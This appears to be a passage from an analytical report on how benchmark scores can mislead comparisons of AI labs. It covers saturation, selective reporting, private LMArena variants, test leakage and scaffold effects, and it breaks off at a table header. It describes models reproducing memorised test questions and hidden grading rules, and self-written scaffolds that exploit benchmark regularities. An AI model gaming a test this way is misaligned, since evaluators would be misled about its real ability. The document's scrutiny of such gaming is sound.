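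Repeated runs on the same task also gave less information than independent runs would have. A model either succeeded on every run of a task or failed on every run in 83% of model-task pairs. The figure would be about 60% if runs were independent and had the chance of success that the straight-line version predicts. A model that has solved a task once will probably solve it again, so five more attempts at that task add much less information than one attempt at each of five new tasks.

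The reanalysis is fairly reassuring for someone who only wants to know who leads. Fithian and Nguyen also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these estimates were almost identical to the straight-line time horizons, so METR's chart seems to rank models by ability quite well, even where its durations are doubtful. The straight-line version also gave every model's curve the same steepness, while METR's original method fits each steepness separately. The straight-line version predicted better on eleven of the twelve measures, so some of the apparent differences in reliability between models may be noise. With a shared steepness, the same model leads at 50% and 80% success.

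According to Fithian and Nguyen, METR had usable times from human testers for only 71% of its tasks and used an expert's estimate for the rest. Even the measured times typically came from about four attempts. When ErnestScribbler accounted for this uncertainty, the intervals around the horizons became 14% wider. Systematic errors in the human times could have a much larger effect. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, in which case the long tasks are longer than they appear and the doubling time would also change.

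Uncertainty about the trend matters when someone claims a model is ahead of schedule. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an earlier reanalysis, fitted four reasonable growth curves to METR's data. All four fit the past about equally well but gave very different forecasts. A judge can use the data to compare existing models without choosing among these curves, but has to choose one to say how far a new model exceeds expectations.

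Some errors affect the ranking. In a March research note, METR (2026) warned that its results were becoming more sensitive to the choice of analysis as models mastered more of its tasks. It had just corrected a mistake in regularization, a technique that keeps fitted curves from becoming too extreme. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on earlier ones. If a new model had a horizon of 12 hours and the previous leader had one of 10, a 20% cut to the new model alone would put it in second place, at 9.6 hours.

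## When a benchmark has run out of room

METR's measurements became less reliable in early 2026 because the best models were succeeding at most of its tasks. Any benchmark with a maximum score can run into this problem. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the top models score close to the practical maximum and their scores no longer reliably separate them. It calls a benchmark stagnant when the top models are tied well below the maximum. A stagnant benchmark may become useful again when someone builds a better model.

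### How a ceiling hides a difference

The S-shaped curve that relates capability to score flattens near the top. On a capability scale where the curve's steepness is 1, a gain of 0.5 lifts a score of 50% to 62%, but lifts a score of 97% only to 98.2%. On a 500-question test, those increases amount to about 61 and six more correct answers, respectively.

Near the top of a benchmark, scores vary less by chance, but leads shrink even more. If the errors are independent, the 12-point lead has a 95% interval of +6.1 to +18.4, while the 1.2-point lead has an interval of −0.7 to +3.1. Although both leads reflect the same gain in capability, testers would need about 250 questions for an 80% chance of detecting the first and about 2,750 for the second.

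In Epoch AI's 2025 data, for example, GPT-5 at medium effort and the smaller GPT-5 mini at high effort both scored 87% on a mock version of the AIME mathematics exam. But GPT-5 led by almost six points on the ECI, and by 25% to 20% on the easier tiers of FrontierMath, where both models were far below the maximum score.

*A benchmark is a sensor*, an essay that uses a simplified version of the ECI, estimates how much precision is lost as scores approach a benchmark's ceiling. A score of 50% on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, implies an ECI of 161.6, give or take 0.75, while a score of 95% implies 176, give or take 4. The essay assumes that scores are equally noisy everywhere on the curve but acknowledges that they vary less near the ends, so the real loss of precision is probably smaller.

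Mistakes in the answer key put the ceiling below 100%. If 4% of a benchmark's listed answers are wrong, a model that solves every problem will score about 96%, so a score of 94% leaves only about two percentage points of room. Assuming a maximum of 100% also makes the model look weaker than it is. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, a score of 94% implies a capability 27.5 points above the benchmark's difficulty if the maximum is 100%, but 38.5 points above it if the maximum is 96%. A score above the practical maximum is suspicious, because a model can match a wrong answer only by luck, by making the same mistake as the question's author or by having seen the answer key.

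### Tests that are too hard

A test can also be so hard that every model scores near zero and a few lucky answers decide the order. In the same Epoch data, the original GPT-4 scored 1% on the mock AIME, while Llama 3.1-8B, a small Meta model, scored 3%. GPT-4 was by far the stronger model and led 92% to 82% on GSM8K's easier problems.

Pass-or-fail standards can also fail to distinguish between models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. That result helps an employer decide whether to rely on these models, but it doesn't show which model came closest.

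### FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath Tier 4 went from too hard to too easy in 14 months. The best score was about 5% when Epoch AI introduced it in July 2025, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro later scored 13% in each of two runs. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* puts the record at 38%. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, which OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, rounds to 98%.

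These scores don't all come from the same test. Epoch released a revised version in June 2026 that reduced Tier 4 from 48 problems to 43. If some of the original Tier 4 problems had wrong answers, as many in the easier tiers did, the revision itself would have raised scores. But it could explain only a small part of the rise from 5% to nearly 100%.

According to systems-analysis.ru, a reference site, two of the 43 problems are public and the main scores use the other 41. Each problem is therefore worth 2.4 percentage points, and Astra's score means it solved 40. A later model could beat Astra by at most one problem, however capable it was, and a lead that small could easily be due to chance.

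Few benchmarks go from one end of the scale to the other this quickly, but saturation is common. Epoch AI estimates that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. Akhtar and colleagues examined 60 benchmarks and rated 29 of them as highly or very highly saturated. Their index compares the best score, $s_1$, with the fifth-best, $s_5$:

$$S = e^{-R^2}, \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE}$$

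Here $SE$ is the standard error of the difference between the two scores. The index is 1 when the top five models are tied and falls toward 0 as the gap grows relative to the error.

The count of 29 depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate the error. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating the results, they treat a test as if it had only the square root of its number of questions, so 500 questions count as about 22. If the top five models on such a test scored between 97% and 98.2%, the index would be 0.94, which they class as very high saturation. With all 500 questions counted, it would be 0.24, which they class as low. When they counted every question on all the benchmarks, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, although the order from most to least saturated hardly changed. Their study is therefore better evidence about which benchmarks are most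 saturated than about how many are saturated.

A benchmark's age is a poor guide to whether it is saturated. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, notes that the study found saturation in 54.5% of benchmarks more than five years old and 42.9% of those less than two years old, a difference that was not statistically significant.

### METR runs short of long tasks

A saturated benchmark can also produce a very wide interval instead of a tie. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, says the interval is so wide because the task set is nearly saturated. The set included 19 software engineering tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

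METR can measure a model's time horizon only with tasks long enough for the model to fail, and it had too few of those to determine how long Opus 4.6's horizon might be. The upper end of the confidence interval is more than five times the estimate, and the lower end is a little less than half of it. A rival with a true horizon of 30 hours could therefore have been much better or much worse than Opus 4.6.

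METR had tried to prevent this. On January 29 it announced a larger collection of tasks, with 31 of eight hours or more instead of 14, which narrowed the interval for Opus 4.5. When it added Opus 4.6 to its chart on February 20, the intervals were very wide again.

Writing longer tasks is slow and expensive, and Cotra doubts that a longer task always requires more ability. A one-hour debugging problem is hard to divide, but a month-long project usually breaks down into shorter pieces. A model that handles each piece well might finish the whole project without any new ability, just as a pupil can finish a hundred-question arithmetic test without being able to concentrate on one problem for an hour. One of Cotra's colleagues suggested measuring difficulty by how long a task takes a large team, since a team can work on separable pieces at the same time.

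METR's November update extended the range by adding longer, more open-ended tasks. Kinniment and colleagues concluded that capabilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Newsroom America reports that METR's original chart showed the length of tasks that models could complete doubling about every four months, and that some capabilities were still growing exponentially in the update. The earlier ceiling therefore came from the limits of the task set and did not show that progress had stopped.

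For longer tasks, METR more often has to estimate how long people take, because paying professionals to spend weeks on each task is impractical. Open-ended tasks also lack answers that a computer can check. Models failed to design useful AI evaluations and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They may have improved faster at work that a computer can check because developers can train them on it more easily. A judge may then find that the leading models succeed at nearly all the checkable tasks and fail at nearly all the open-ended ones, so that neither kind shows which lab is ahead.

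### What a composite index can do about it

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* calls the index "saturation-proof". The index links easy benchmarks to harder ones, so it can compare GPT-4 with a 2026 model even though no single benchmark separates all the models between them.

But the ECI still needs some tests that the newest models haven't mastered. Suppose a model takes 40 benchmarks with equal slopes and equally noisy results, and scores 97% on 36 of them and 50% on the other four. By the weighting formula in the section on composite indices, those four would count for about as much as the other 36 combined. The error in the model's capability estimate would be more than twice as large as if it had scored 50% on all 40.

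The few unsaturated tests may also cover only one or two skills. FrontierMath Tier 4 cannot have contributed much to Claude Fable 5.2's five-point lead over GPT-6 Astra, because Astra had missed only one of its problems. Anyone relying on the lead needs to know which benchmarks produced it and whether they test the abilities at issue.

### Perfect scores

Tim H found in November that the Bayesian ECI is sensitive to clipping. This sensitivity matters more as leading models reach perfect scores. OpenAI reported, for example, that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark.

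Suppose, as an invented example, that nine benchmarks each imply a model's capability is 170, and the model has a perfect score on a tenth benchmark with a difficulty of 145 and a slope of 0.1. If the operator clips that score to 99%, it implies a capability of about 191. If the operator clips it to 99.9%, it implies about 214. A simple average of the ten results would be 172.1 in the first case and 174.4 in the second. The choice of clipping value alone therefore changes the average by 2.3 points, almost half of Fable 5.2's lead over Astra. Giving near-perfect scores less weight would reduce the effect.

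A perfect score sets a lower limit on a model's capability but no upper limit. If a model answers all 41 questions on a test correctly, testers can be 95% confident that it would get at least 93% of similar questions right. With 500 questions, the figure is 99.4%. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, these results put the model's capability at least 26 and 51 points above the benchmark's difficulty, respectively. A judge can ask the index's operator to calculate the ranking twice, with scores clipped at 99% and then at 99.9%. If the leader changes, the index hasn't established who is ahead.

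### Recognizing a ceiling

The clearest sign of a ceiling is that several leading models score within a few points of the practical maximum and differ by less than the margin of error. The evidence is stronger if the same models differ clearly on harder tests of the same ability. A judge with access to the individual answers can also look at the remaining failures. If every model fails the same few questions, and experts find mistakes in those questions, the models have probably reached the practical maximum.

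Labs may also stop publishing scores on a saturated benchmark. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no reported scores for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5 on MMLU or MATH-500, a 500-problem math test. A missing score is weaker evidence of saturation, because a lab may also omit one to save money or avoid publishing a bad result.

Whether a benchmark is saturated can depend on the software used to run the models. OpenAI says that Astra saturated ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, with a score of 99.9%. But Buntz (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* that Astra scored far lower with the standard software that every lab can use, so there was still plenty of room to compare models under those conditions.

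When two models have both reached a benchmark's ceiling, their scores can't show whether one leads or they are level. The 1.2-point gap between 97% and 98.2% on 500 questions is too small to establish a lead. But its confidence interval runs from −0.7 to +3.1 points, so the models would pass a parity test with a 4-point margin, even though the same difference in capability would produce a 12-point lead on a test of the right difficulty. A lab that had promised to stay level could therefore pass the parity test easily by choosing saturated benchmarks.

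When two models score near a benchmark's ceiling, the benchmark can still show that a third model scoring 80% is behind both. It can also establish a lead when only the new model has reached the ceiling. If the best earlier model scored 60% and the new one scores 98%, the new one is clearly ahead, though the benchmark can't show by how much.

Before seeing the new model's results, a judge can set a rule for saturated benchmarks, such as ignoring any on which both models score above 90% of the practical maximum. If that leaves too few benchmarks to cover the ability in question, someone has to test both models on harder tasks before the judge can reach a verdict.

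## How reported scores are selected

A launch table shows only some of the results a lab has. The lab chooses the benchmarks, the rival models, the number of attempts at each question, and the tools and computing time each model gets. It also decides whether to test the rivals itself or copy their scores. Each choice can change the size of a lead, and sometimes who has it, even if every number in the table is accurate.

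### Benchmarks and rivals

Leaving out tests on which a new model did badly makes its lead look larger. Suppose two equally able models take 20 tests, and the lead on each test has a standard error of 1.5 points. A lab that publishes only its five best results will show an average lead of about 1.8 points by chance alone. Selection can inflate the lead further if the models have different strengths. When GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied on the Artificial Analysis index, each led on at least two tests, so either company could have published a table of two tests with its own model ahead on both.

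Overlapping tests have a similar effect. HumanEval+ uses HumanEval's programming problems with stricter checks, so including both in a table counts one skill twice. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) warns that listing the same questions as two separate benchmarks could roughly double their influence on the original ECI.

Readers can look for omissions by comparing a lab's launch table with its previous one and with its rivals' tables. If a benchmark has disappeared, it may have become saturated, or the new model may have done badly on it. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) kept only the tests that more than one lab had chosen for the benchmark tables in five labs' release reports. This removes tests that only one lab favors, but also any good new test that only one lab has tried.

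It isn't clear how common this kind of selection is. Ho and colleagues compared capability estimates based on benchmarks that labs report with estimates based on benchmarks they don't report, and found no statistically significant sign of strategic reporting. This is somewhat reassuring about labs in general, but a comparison across many models could miss one lab's choices at one launch.

Comparing the new model with an old version of a rival also enlarges the lead, as in the Claude 3 table. By contrast, according to Onyx Digital Intelligence's *The table was honest* (2026), when xAI launched Grok 4.6 in August 2026, it gave each rival the best score that its maker or anyone else had published, and rivals came first on seven of the ten benchmarks. Readers can check the exact version and effort setting of every model, which are often in a footnote.

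### Attempts, tools and thinking time

In February 2025 xAI reported that Grok 3 had scored 93.3 on that year's AIME mathematics exam and the smaller Grok 3 mini 90.8. Data Phoenix (2025) explains that these were cons@64 scores, meaning the model answers each problem 64 times and only its most common answer counts. With one attempt, Grok 3 scored 77.3 and Grok 3 mini scored 82. OpenAI's o3-mini had scored 86.6 at its high setting, which was 6.7 points below Grok 3's cons@64 score but 9.3 points above Grok 3's single-attempt score.

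An OpenAI employee objected that xAI had left o3-mini's score with 64 attempts out of its chart. Igor Babuschkin of xAI called the allegations completely wrong and said xAI had used OpenAI's own method. The news site LatestLY notes that OpenAI had published similarly misleading charts, though they compared only its own models. Babuschkin was right that the method wasn't new, but that doesn't justify giving one company's model 64 attempts and another's only one.

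Voting can raise a score substantially. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 40% of the time, gives one particular wrong answer 20% of the time and scatters the rest among many others. With 64 attempts, the right answer will be the most common about 98% of the time. But if the model's most likely answer is wrong, voting makes it fail more often. Some labs instead report pass@$k$, which counts a problem as solved if any of $k$ attempts succeeds. A model with a 30% chance per attempt has an 83% chance of at least one success in five. Labs should label each score as pass@1, pass@5 or cons@64, and readers should not compare scores with different labels.

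Tools and scaffolds can matter as much as extra attempts. A custom adapter raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by 37 points. The program that marks the answers can also affect the score. *Rollout Cards* (2026) lists 37 discrepancies between the rules that testing programs use to score or report results. In five of them, applying different rules to the same output gave different results.

*Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes flagging a score when different settings or different testers produce results more than 5% of the scale apart. On a 100-point test, that is five points, more than many of the leads that labs advertise. A difference in settings can therefore change which lab ranks first without triggering the flag.

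### Copied scores and reruns

*The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on models with downloadable weights. Labs reran the rival models under a common setup for only eight of the reports, as Mistral did for its 7B model. Twenty-two reports took some or all of the rivals' scores from other reports, and eight included a third-party evaluation.

Copying a rival's published score can help either side. Developers usually choose settings that suit their own models, so the copied score may show the rival at its best, but it may also be out of date. A lab that tests the rival's model itself can use identical settings for both models, but it has little reason to work hard on the rival's prompts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says that third-party scores are often substantially lower than developers' own. A table would therefore be most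 misleading if it put a lab's own score for its model next to an outsider's score for the rival.

Self-reported scores can be much higher than independent ones. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) puts the state of the art on that coding benchmark at 74.9% in August 2025, the month OpenAI launched GPT-5. When the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, ran the benchmark itself, it got 66.7% for Claude Opus 4 and 63.0% for GPT-5. A new model with a self-reported 72% would appear to lead those results by more than five points, but the lead might come entirely from differences in testing methods.

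### Private variants on LMArena

Labs can also choose which version of a model to submit. On LMArena, a provider could test many variants privately and publish the rating of only the best one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* investigated this practice using data from 2 million contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. To find unreleased models, it also used about 5,800 contests collected from the site between January and March 2025. It traced 27 private variants to Meta, which tested them shortly before releasing Llama 4, and ten to Google, but found none from academic labs.

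The researchers used a simulation to estimate the benefit, but they describe its results inconsistently. One passage reports a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, and another reports about 50 from twenty. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* makes the fair criticism that the simulated gain depends on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differ.

The Leaderboard Illusion also reports an experiment on LMArena itself. Two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from Cohere, received ratings of 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the difference was within the margin of error, which is true, since the 17-point gap has a standard error of about 15 points. But a lab can still benefit from a chance difference by publishing the 1069 and discarding the 1052. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B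 scored 1059 and 1097. That gap is a little over twice its standard error, so at least part of it was probably real.

Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product. LMArena said that its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any provider could enter as many variants as the site had room for, and that it had helped Cohere test nine. It estimated that selection added about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this gain would disappear as new votes came in.

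A worked example shows how large the effect should be. Suppose a lab enters $k$ equally good variants, and each takes part in $n$ contests against opponents of about its own strength. Ignoring ties, the standard error of each rating is about $347/\sqrt{n}$ points, so the best rating will on average be too high by

$$e_k \times \frac{347}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $e_k$ is the average amount by which luck raises the best score among $k$ entries, measured in standard errors, as in the section on error. With 1,000 votes per variant, the standard error is about 11 points, close to that for the identical Aya models. The best of ten variants will then score about 17 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 22. For 50 variants with 3,000 votes each, the formula gives 14 points, close to LMArena's estimate.

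A 17-point advantage raises a model's chance of winning a contest only from 50% to 52.4%, but it can easily change the ranking. Suppose a rival enters one model that really is 10 points better than each of the ten variants. The highest-scoring variant will still finish ahead of it about 70% of the time.

New votes remove this advantage gradually if the site adds them to the old ones. After another 2,000 votes, the 17 points would shrink to about 6. Discarding the votes from before the release would remove the advantage immediately. LMArena promised to mark a score as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes, but only if the provider had tested more than ten variants in parallel. By April 2026 the site, now called Arena, marked every score from before a model's public release as preliminary (Arena, 2026). It also requires access to the model for at least 30 days and a public commitment to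 release it within two weeks of the score.

### The Llama 4 entry

When Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, selection did more than exploit luck, because the reported LMArena score came from a different version than the one released. That score, 1417, put the model in second place behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Willison, in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, at first assumed that the released model had earned it, then noticed that the announcement attributed it to an "experimental chat version". LMArena later published more than 2,000 of the model's contests. According to The Decoder (2025), they showed that the experimental version wrote longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons.

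LMArena then tested the version that people could download. Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that it placed around 32nd, below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Luck is unlikely to explain a drop of 30 places, since only four models ranked between the identical copies of Aya. Meta had probably tuned the experimental version to please voters.

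Meta said it was experimenting with different versions. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that LMArena did not forbid customized models, and that the entry's name included the word "Experimental". LMArena tightened its rules and said Meta should have made the customization clearer. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that the results were "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. A table made this way doesn't describe any one model. Readers can guard against this by checking that every score belongs to the same named version, and that they can use that version themselves.

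### Test questions in the training data

If a benchmark's questions enter a model's training data, the model may remember answers that it couldn't have worked out. OpenAI looked for this in SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from public software projects. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns per task. All three reproduced the original human-written fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. OpenAI also had engineers review 138 tasks that an earlier model often failed, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and urged other labs to do the same. Claude models had tended to do unusually well on SWE-bench Verified, so dropping it may also have suited OpenAI, but OpenAI published good evidence that the benchmark was faulty.

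A lab may also have privileged access to a test. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and could see most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed to the benchmark learned this only on the day OpenAI announced o3's results. *The Benchmark Trap* adds that OpenAI agreed only verbally not to train on the problems. This doesn't show that OpenAI trained on them, but readers needed to know about the arrangement to judge the score.

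Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, detected some leaks directly. They gave each of four base models, which have been through only the first stage of training, a few solved examples and one test question, and let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base often continued with the next questions in the test, word for word and with their answers. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval this way, including a spelling mistake, along with 85% of the science test OpenBookQA and 80% of GSM8K. The researchers then recalculated each model's average on 20 benchmarks, giving no credit for any question the model had recited.

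| Base model | Original average | Average with no credit for recited questions |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview (Tencent) | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (DeepSeek) | 77.95 | 76.48 |

ERNIE's fall from first place to last doesn't prove that it is the weakest of the four, because the adjustment assumes that a model would have failed every question it recited. ERNIE's GSM8K score drops from 91% to 17%, yet it solved about 86% of the questions it did not recite. The corresponding figure on OpenBookQA is about 97%. ERNIE may also have been trained on those questions without reciting them, so its real ability remains unknown. Because of the leak, its original lead is not evidence of greater ability, but the adjusted scores don't establish a new ranking either.

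Leaks can also affect finished products. Terminal-Bench 4.0 grades answers using rules that don't appear in the instructions. Qin and colleagues used an AI judge to check whether Moonshot's models mentioned these rules while working. Kimi K3.1 Pro did so on 9 of 63 tasks, and its predecessor, Kimi K3, did so on 1. One task asked for a harmony in the style of Bach without specifying vocal ranges. When the researchers asked K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it gave all four ranges that the hidden test checked.

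The researchers also compared two models' results on 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, with their results on MaxxBench, another team's altered versions of the same tasks. K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. The altered tasks may simply have been harder, but K3.1 Pro's lead also shrank, from 8 points to 5.5.

Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that K3.1 Pro had overtaken GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index. Artificial Analysis runs its tests itself, but that doesn't prevent inflated scores if a model was exposed to a test beforehand. Terminal-Bench 4.0 makes up 10% of version 5.0.1 of the index. If leaked rules raised a model's score on it by 10 points, the index would rise by one point, as much as several of the leads that made news in 2026.

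Proving that a test has not leaked is much harder than finding a leak. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites a review of 55 studies that concluded no detection method is consistently reliable. Labs can delete exact copies of test questions before training, but *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that paraphrases, discussions and fragments of solutions may remain.

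### Selecting scores to look level

A lab that wants to claim parity can make the same choices in reverse. It can omit the tests its model wins, give its model one attempt while quoting rivals' best results, or publish the rating of its worst variant. It can also delay its results until a rival has caught up, or compare its model with a rival's stronger, unreleased model.

There appears to be no documented case of a lab doing any of this to claim parity. Labs do sometimes publish comparisons they mostly lose, as xAI did in its table for Grok 4.6, but nothing suggests that xAI was hiding a lead. In the Claude 3 dispute, outsiders claimed parity, and Anthropic reportedly rejected the claim.

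The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that labs don't withhold winning scores. Customers can discover that a model is worse than advertised by using it, as they did with Llama 4, but they have nothing to check if a lab never publishes a winning score. Labs have also had far more to gain from advertising a lead than from hiding one, although that could change if a lead begins to trigger obligations.

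### What the remedies cost

Independent reruns deal with most of the choices above. When xAI told the ARC Prize Foundation about Grok 4's results on the foundation's reasoning puzzles, the foundation tested the model itself, according to Scientific American. But someone has to pay for such tests, and the lab has to provide access, which it may not want to do before release. Independent testers also make their own choices. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* says that Epoch runs 484 of the benchmark's 500 tasks and significantly upgraded its scaffold in February 2026, so a difference between its scores from before and after the upgrade may not reflect the models.

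Once a benchmark's questions have leaked, the only fix is to write new ones. DeepSWE, whose results Epoch AI republishes, has 113 tasks written from scratch, each with a hand-written grading program. Each model configuration attempts the full set four times. Such tasks are slow to write, and they too can leak once many labs have used them. K3.1 Pro's lower score on MaxxBench may mean that models are already too closely fitted to DeepSWE.

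Identical settings make a comparison fair in one sense, but they may suit one model better than another. For example, a scaffold that one lab designed around its own model could lower a rival model's score. Testers can report both each model's score under common settings and its best score under its maker's settings, though this roughly doubles the cost of testing.

Full publication would stop labs from discarding bad results. *The Leaderboard Illusion* recommends that LMArena publish the score of every variant and limit how many each provider can test at once, perhaps to three. But labs would then reveal unreleased models to competitors, and might test fewer of them. LMArena defends private testing as a way for labs to find their best model. Publishing every question and answer would also spread the test material and could expose sensitive information. For dangerous subjects such as chemistry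 and biology, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) suggests that labs give the full details to an independent third party and state publicly in advance what results would change their conclusions.

A lab could at least list every benchmark it ran on the new model, including those whose scores it keeps private. This would take almost no effort and would show readers which results to ask for.

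## Abilities that appear only after release

Release-day scores can understate what a model can do, even if the lab publishes all of them. They measure how well the model did with the prompts, tools and time that testers gave it, and people usually find better ways to use a model after it comes out. Luck aside, a release-day score is therefore a lower bound on the model's ability. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test showed and what the same model can do when used more effectively.

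Nobody can measure the whole gap, because that would require knowing the best possible setup. Researchers measure parts of it by retesting the same model with a different setup. Some models gain far more than others from a better setup, so a model that trailed on release day may have been the more capable one.

### A common scale for improvements

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, surveyed methods for improving a model after its main training. To compare them, they asked how much extra training computation would have produced the same gain. Suppose a lab trains a model with an amount of computation $C$, and some method then raises its score from $p$ to $p^*$. If a model without the method would need computation $C'$ to score $p^*$, the compute-equivalent gain is

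$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

One method added a verifier, a second model that rated 100 candidate solutions to a math problem and submitted the one it rated highest. With a verifier, a small version of GPT-3 outscored a version trained with about 26 times as much computation, so the gain was equivalent to more than a 26-fold increase in training computation. Where no such pair of models existed, Davidson and colleagues sometimes estimated the gain from a trend. On another math test, about 200 times as much computation raised the score by 20 points, and a better way of training the verifier raised it by 8. If every doubling of computation adds the same number of points, the better verifier was equivalent to about 8 times as much computation ($200^{8/20}$).

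Most of the methods had a gain above 5, and many were above 20. The further training they required usually cost less than 1% of the original training, but some methods made each answer at least 100 times as expensive.

These figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues took them from the papers that introduced each method, whose authors had an incentive to choose tests that favored it. A very high figure can also mean that extra training barely helps on that test. For one combination of methods on a math benchmark, the estimate was 1.2 million, which Davidson and colleagues thought implausible. Most of the methods also helped with only some kinds of task, and combining two of them probably gives less than the product of their separate gains. The survey shows that cheap methods can matter a great deal, but not how much they would raise a current model's score on a broad index.

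### Prompts and tools

Better prompts seem to help less than they used to, at least on simple questions. In *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025), an elaborate prompt raised GPT-4o's score on 100 problems by 9 points but did nothing for GPT-5, which had already scored 97% without it and so could have gained at most 3 points. Epoch AI tried various prompts and temperatures with gpt-oss, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, and got scores from 74% to 80% on GPQA Diamond. On such a small test, that difference could easily be chance.

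Tools can make up for a large difference in training computation. Davidson and colleagues describe Toolformer, a small model that learned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of mathematics and factual knowledge, although GPT-3 took about 20 times as much computation to train.

A model's score can depend even on the interface testers use to send it questions. Epoch AI notes that the Chinese lab MiniMax reported a score 23 percentage points higher with its own interface than with the standard one on tau-bench, a test in which the model deals with a simulated user. An outside tester who used the standard interface on release day would have badly underestimated the model.

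### Scaffolds

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models with three scaffolds on 139 questions from GAIA, a test for general assistants that involves browsing the web and reading files. In the simplest scaffold, the model acts, looks at the result and acts again. The second has the model write a plan first, and the third divides the work between a planner, an actor and a rater. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 percentage points higher with its best scaffold than with its worst, while GPT-5.5 scored only 6 points higher. The results contradicted Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold.

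The 28-point figure excludes runs affected by a software fault, and counting those runs as failures reduces it to 14 points. The simplest scaffold also had different tools from the other two, so the way the scaffolds organized the work may not explain the whole difference. But Epoch AI also reports large effects on SWE-bench Verified, where switching scaffolds changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

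Other comparisons found much smaller effects. METR (2026) tested whether Claude Code and Codex, the coding products of Anthropic and OpenAI, gave longer time horizons than its own general-purpose scaffolds. When METR resampled its results many times to allow for chance, Claude Opus 4.5 did better with Claude Code in 50.7% of the samples, about the same as a coin toss, and GPT-5 did better with Codex in only 14.5%. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* found that the choice among three scaffolds changed a model's success rate by at most 8 points, but changed the number of tokens per solved task by a factor of up to 40 (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write).

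The studies may disagree because it is easy to build a bad scaffold. In an earlier experiment, METR (2024) found that two open-source scaffolds did noticeably worse than its own very simple one with the same model. Replacing a poor scaffold with a decent one can help a lot, but further elaboration may help very little. If so, a lab that tries several good scaffolds before release will find most of the improvement that scaffolds can provide at the time.

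Scaffolds keep improving, partly because AI models now write them. On one of the two platforms in *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini gained 17 percentage points from a scaffold it wrote for itself and 31 from scaffolds that stronger models wrote for it. The best scaffolds worked partly by exploiting regularities in the benchmark, so some of the gain wouldn't carry over to other work. Still, the result suggests that an old model's scores can keep rising as labs release stronger models to write scaffolds for it.

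### More computation and more attempts

A model that fails a hard task may have run out of tokens. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six Anthropic and OpenAI models much larger token budgets than testers usually allow. The table shows the average gain from exceeding the usual budget, or the top of the usual range where budgets vary.

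| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget tested | Average gain (points) |
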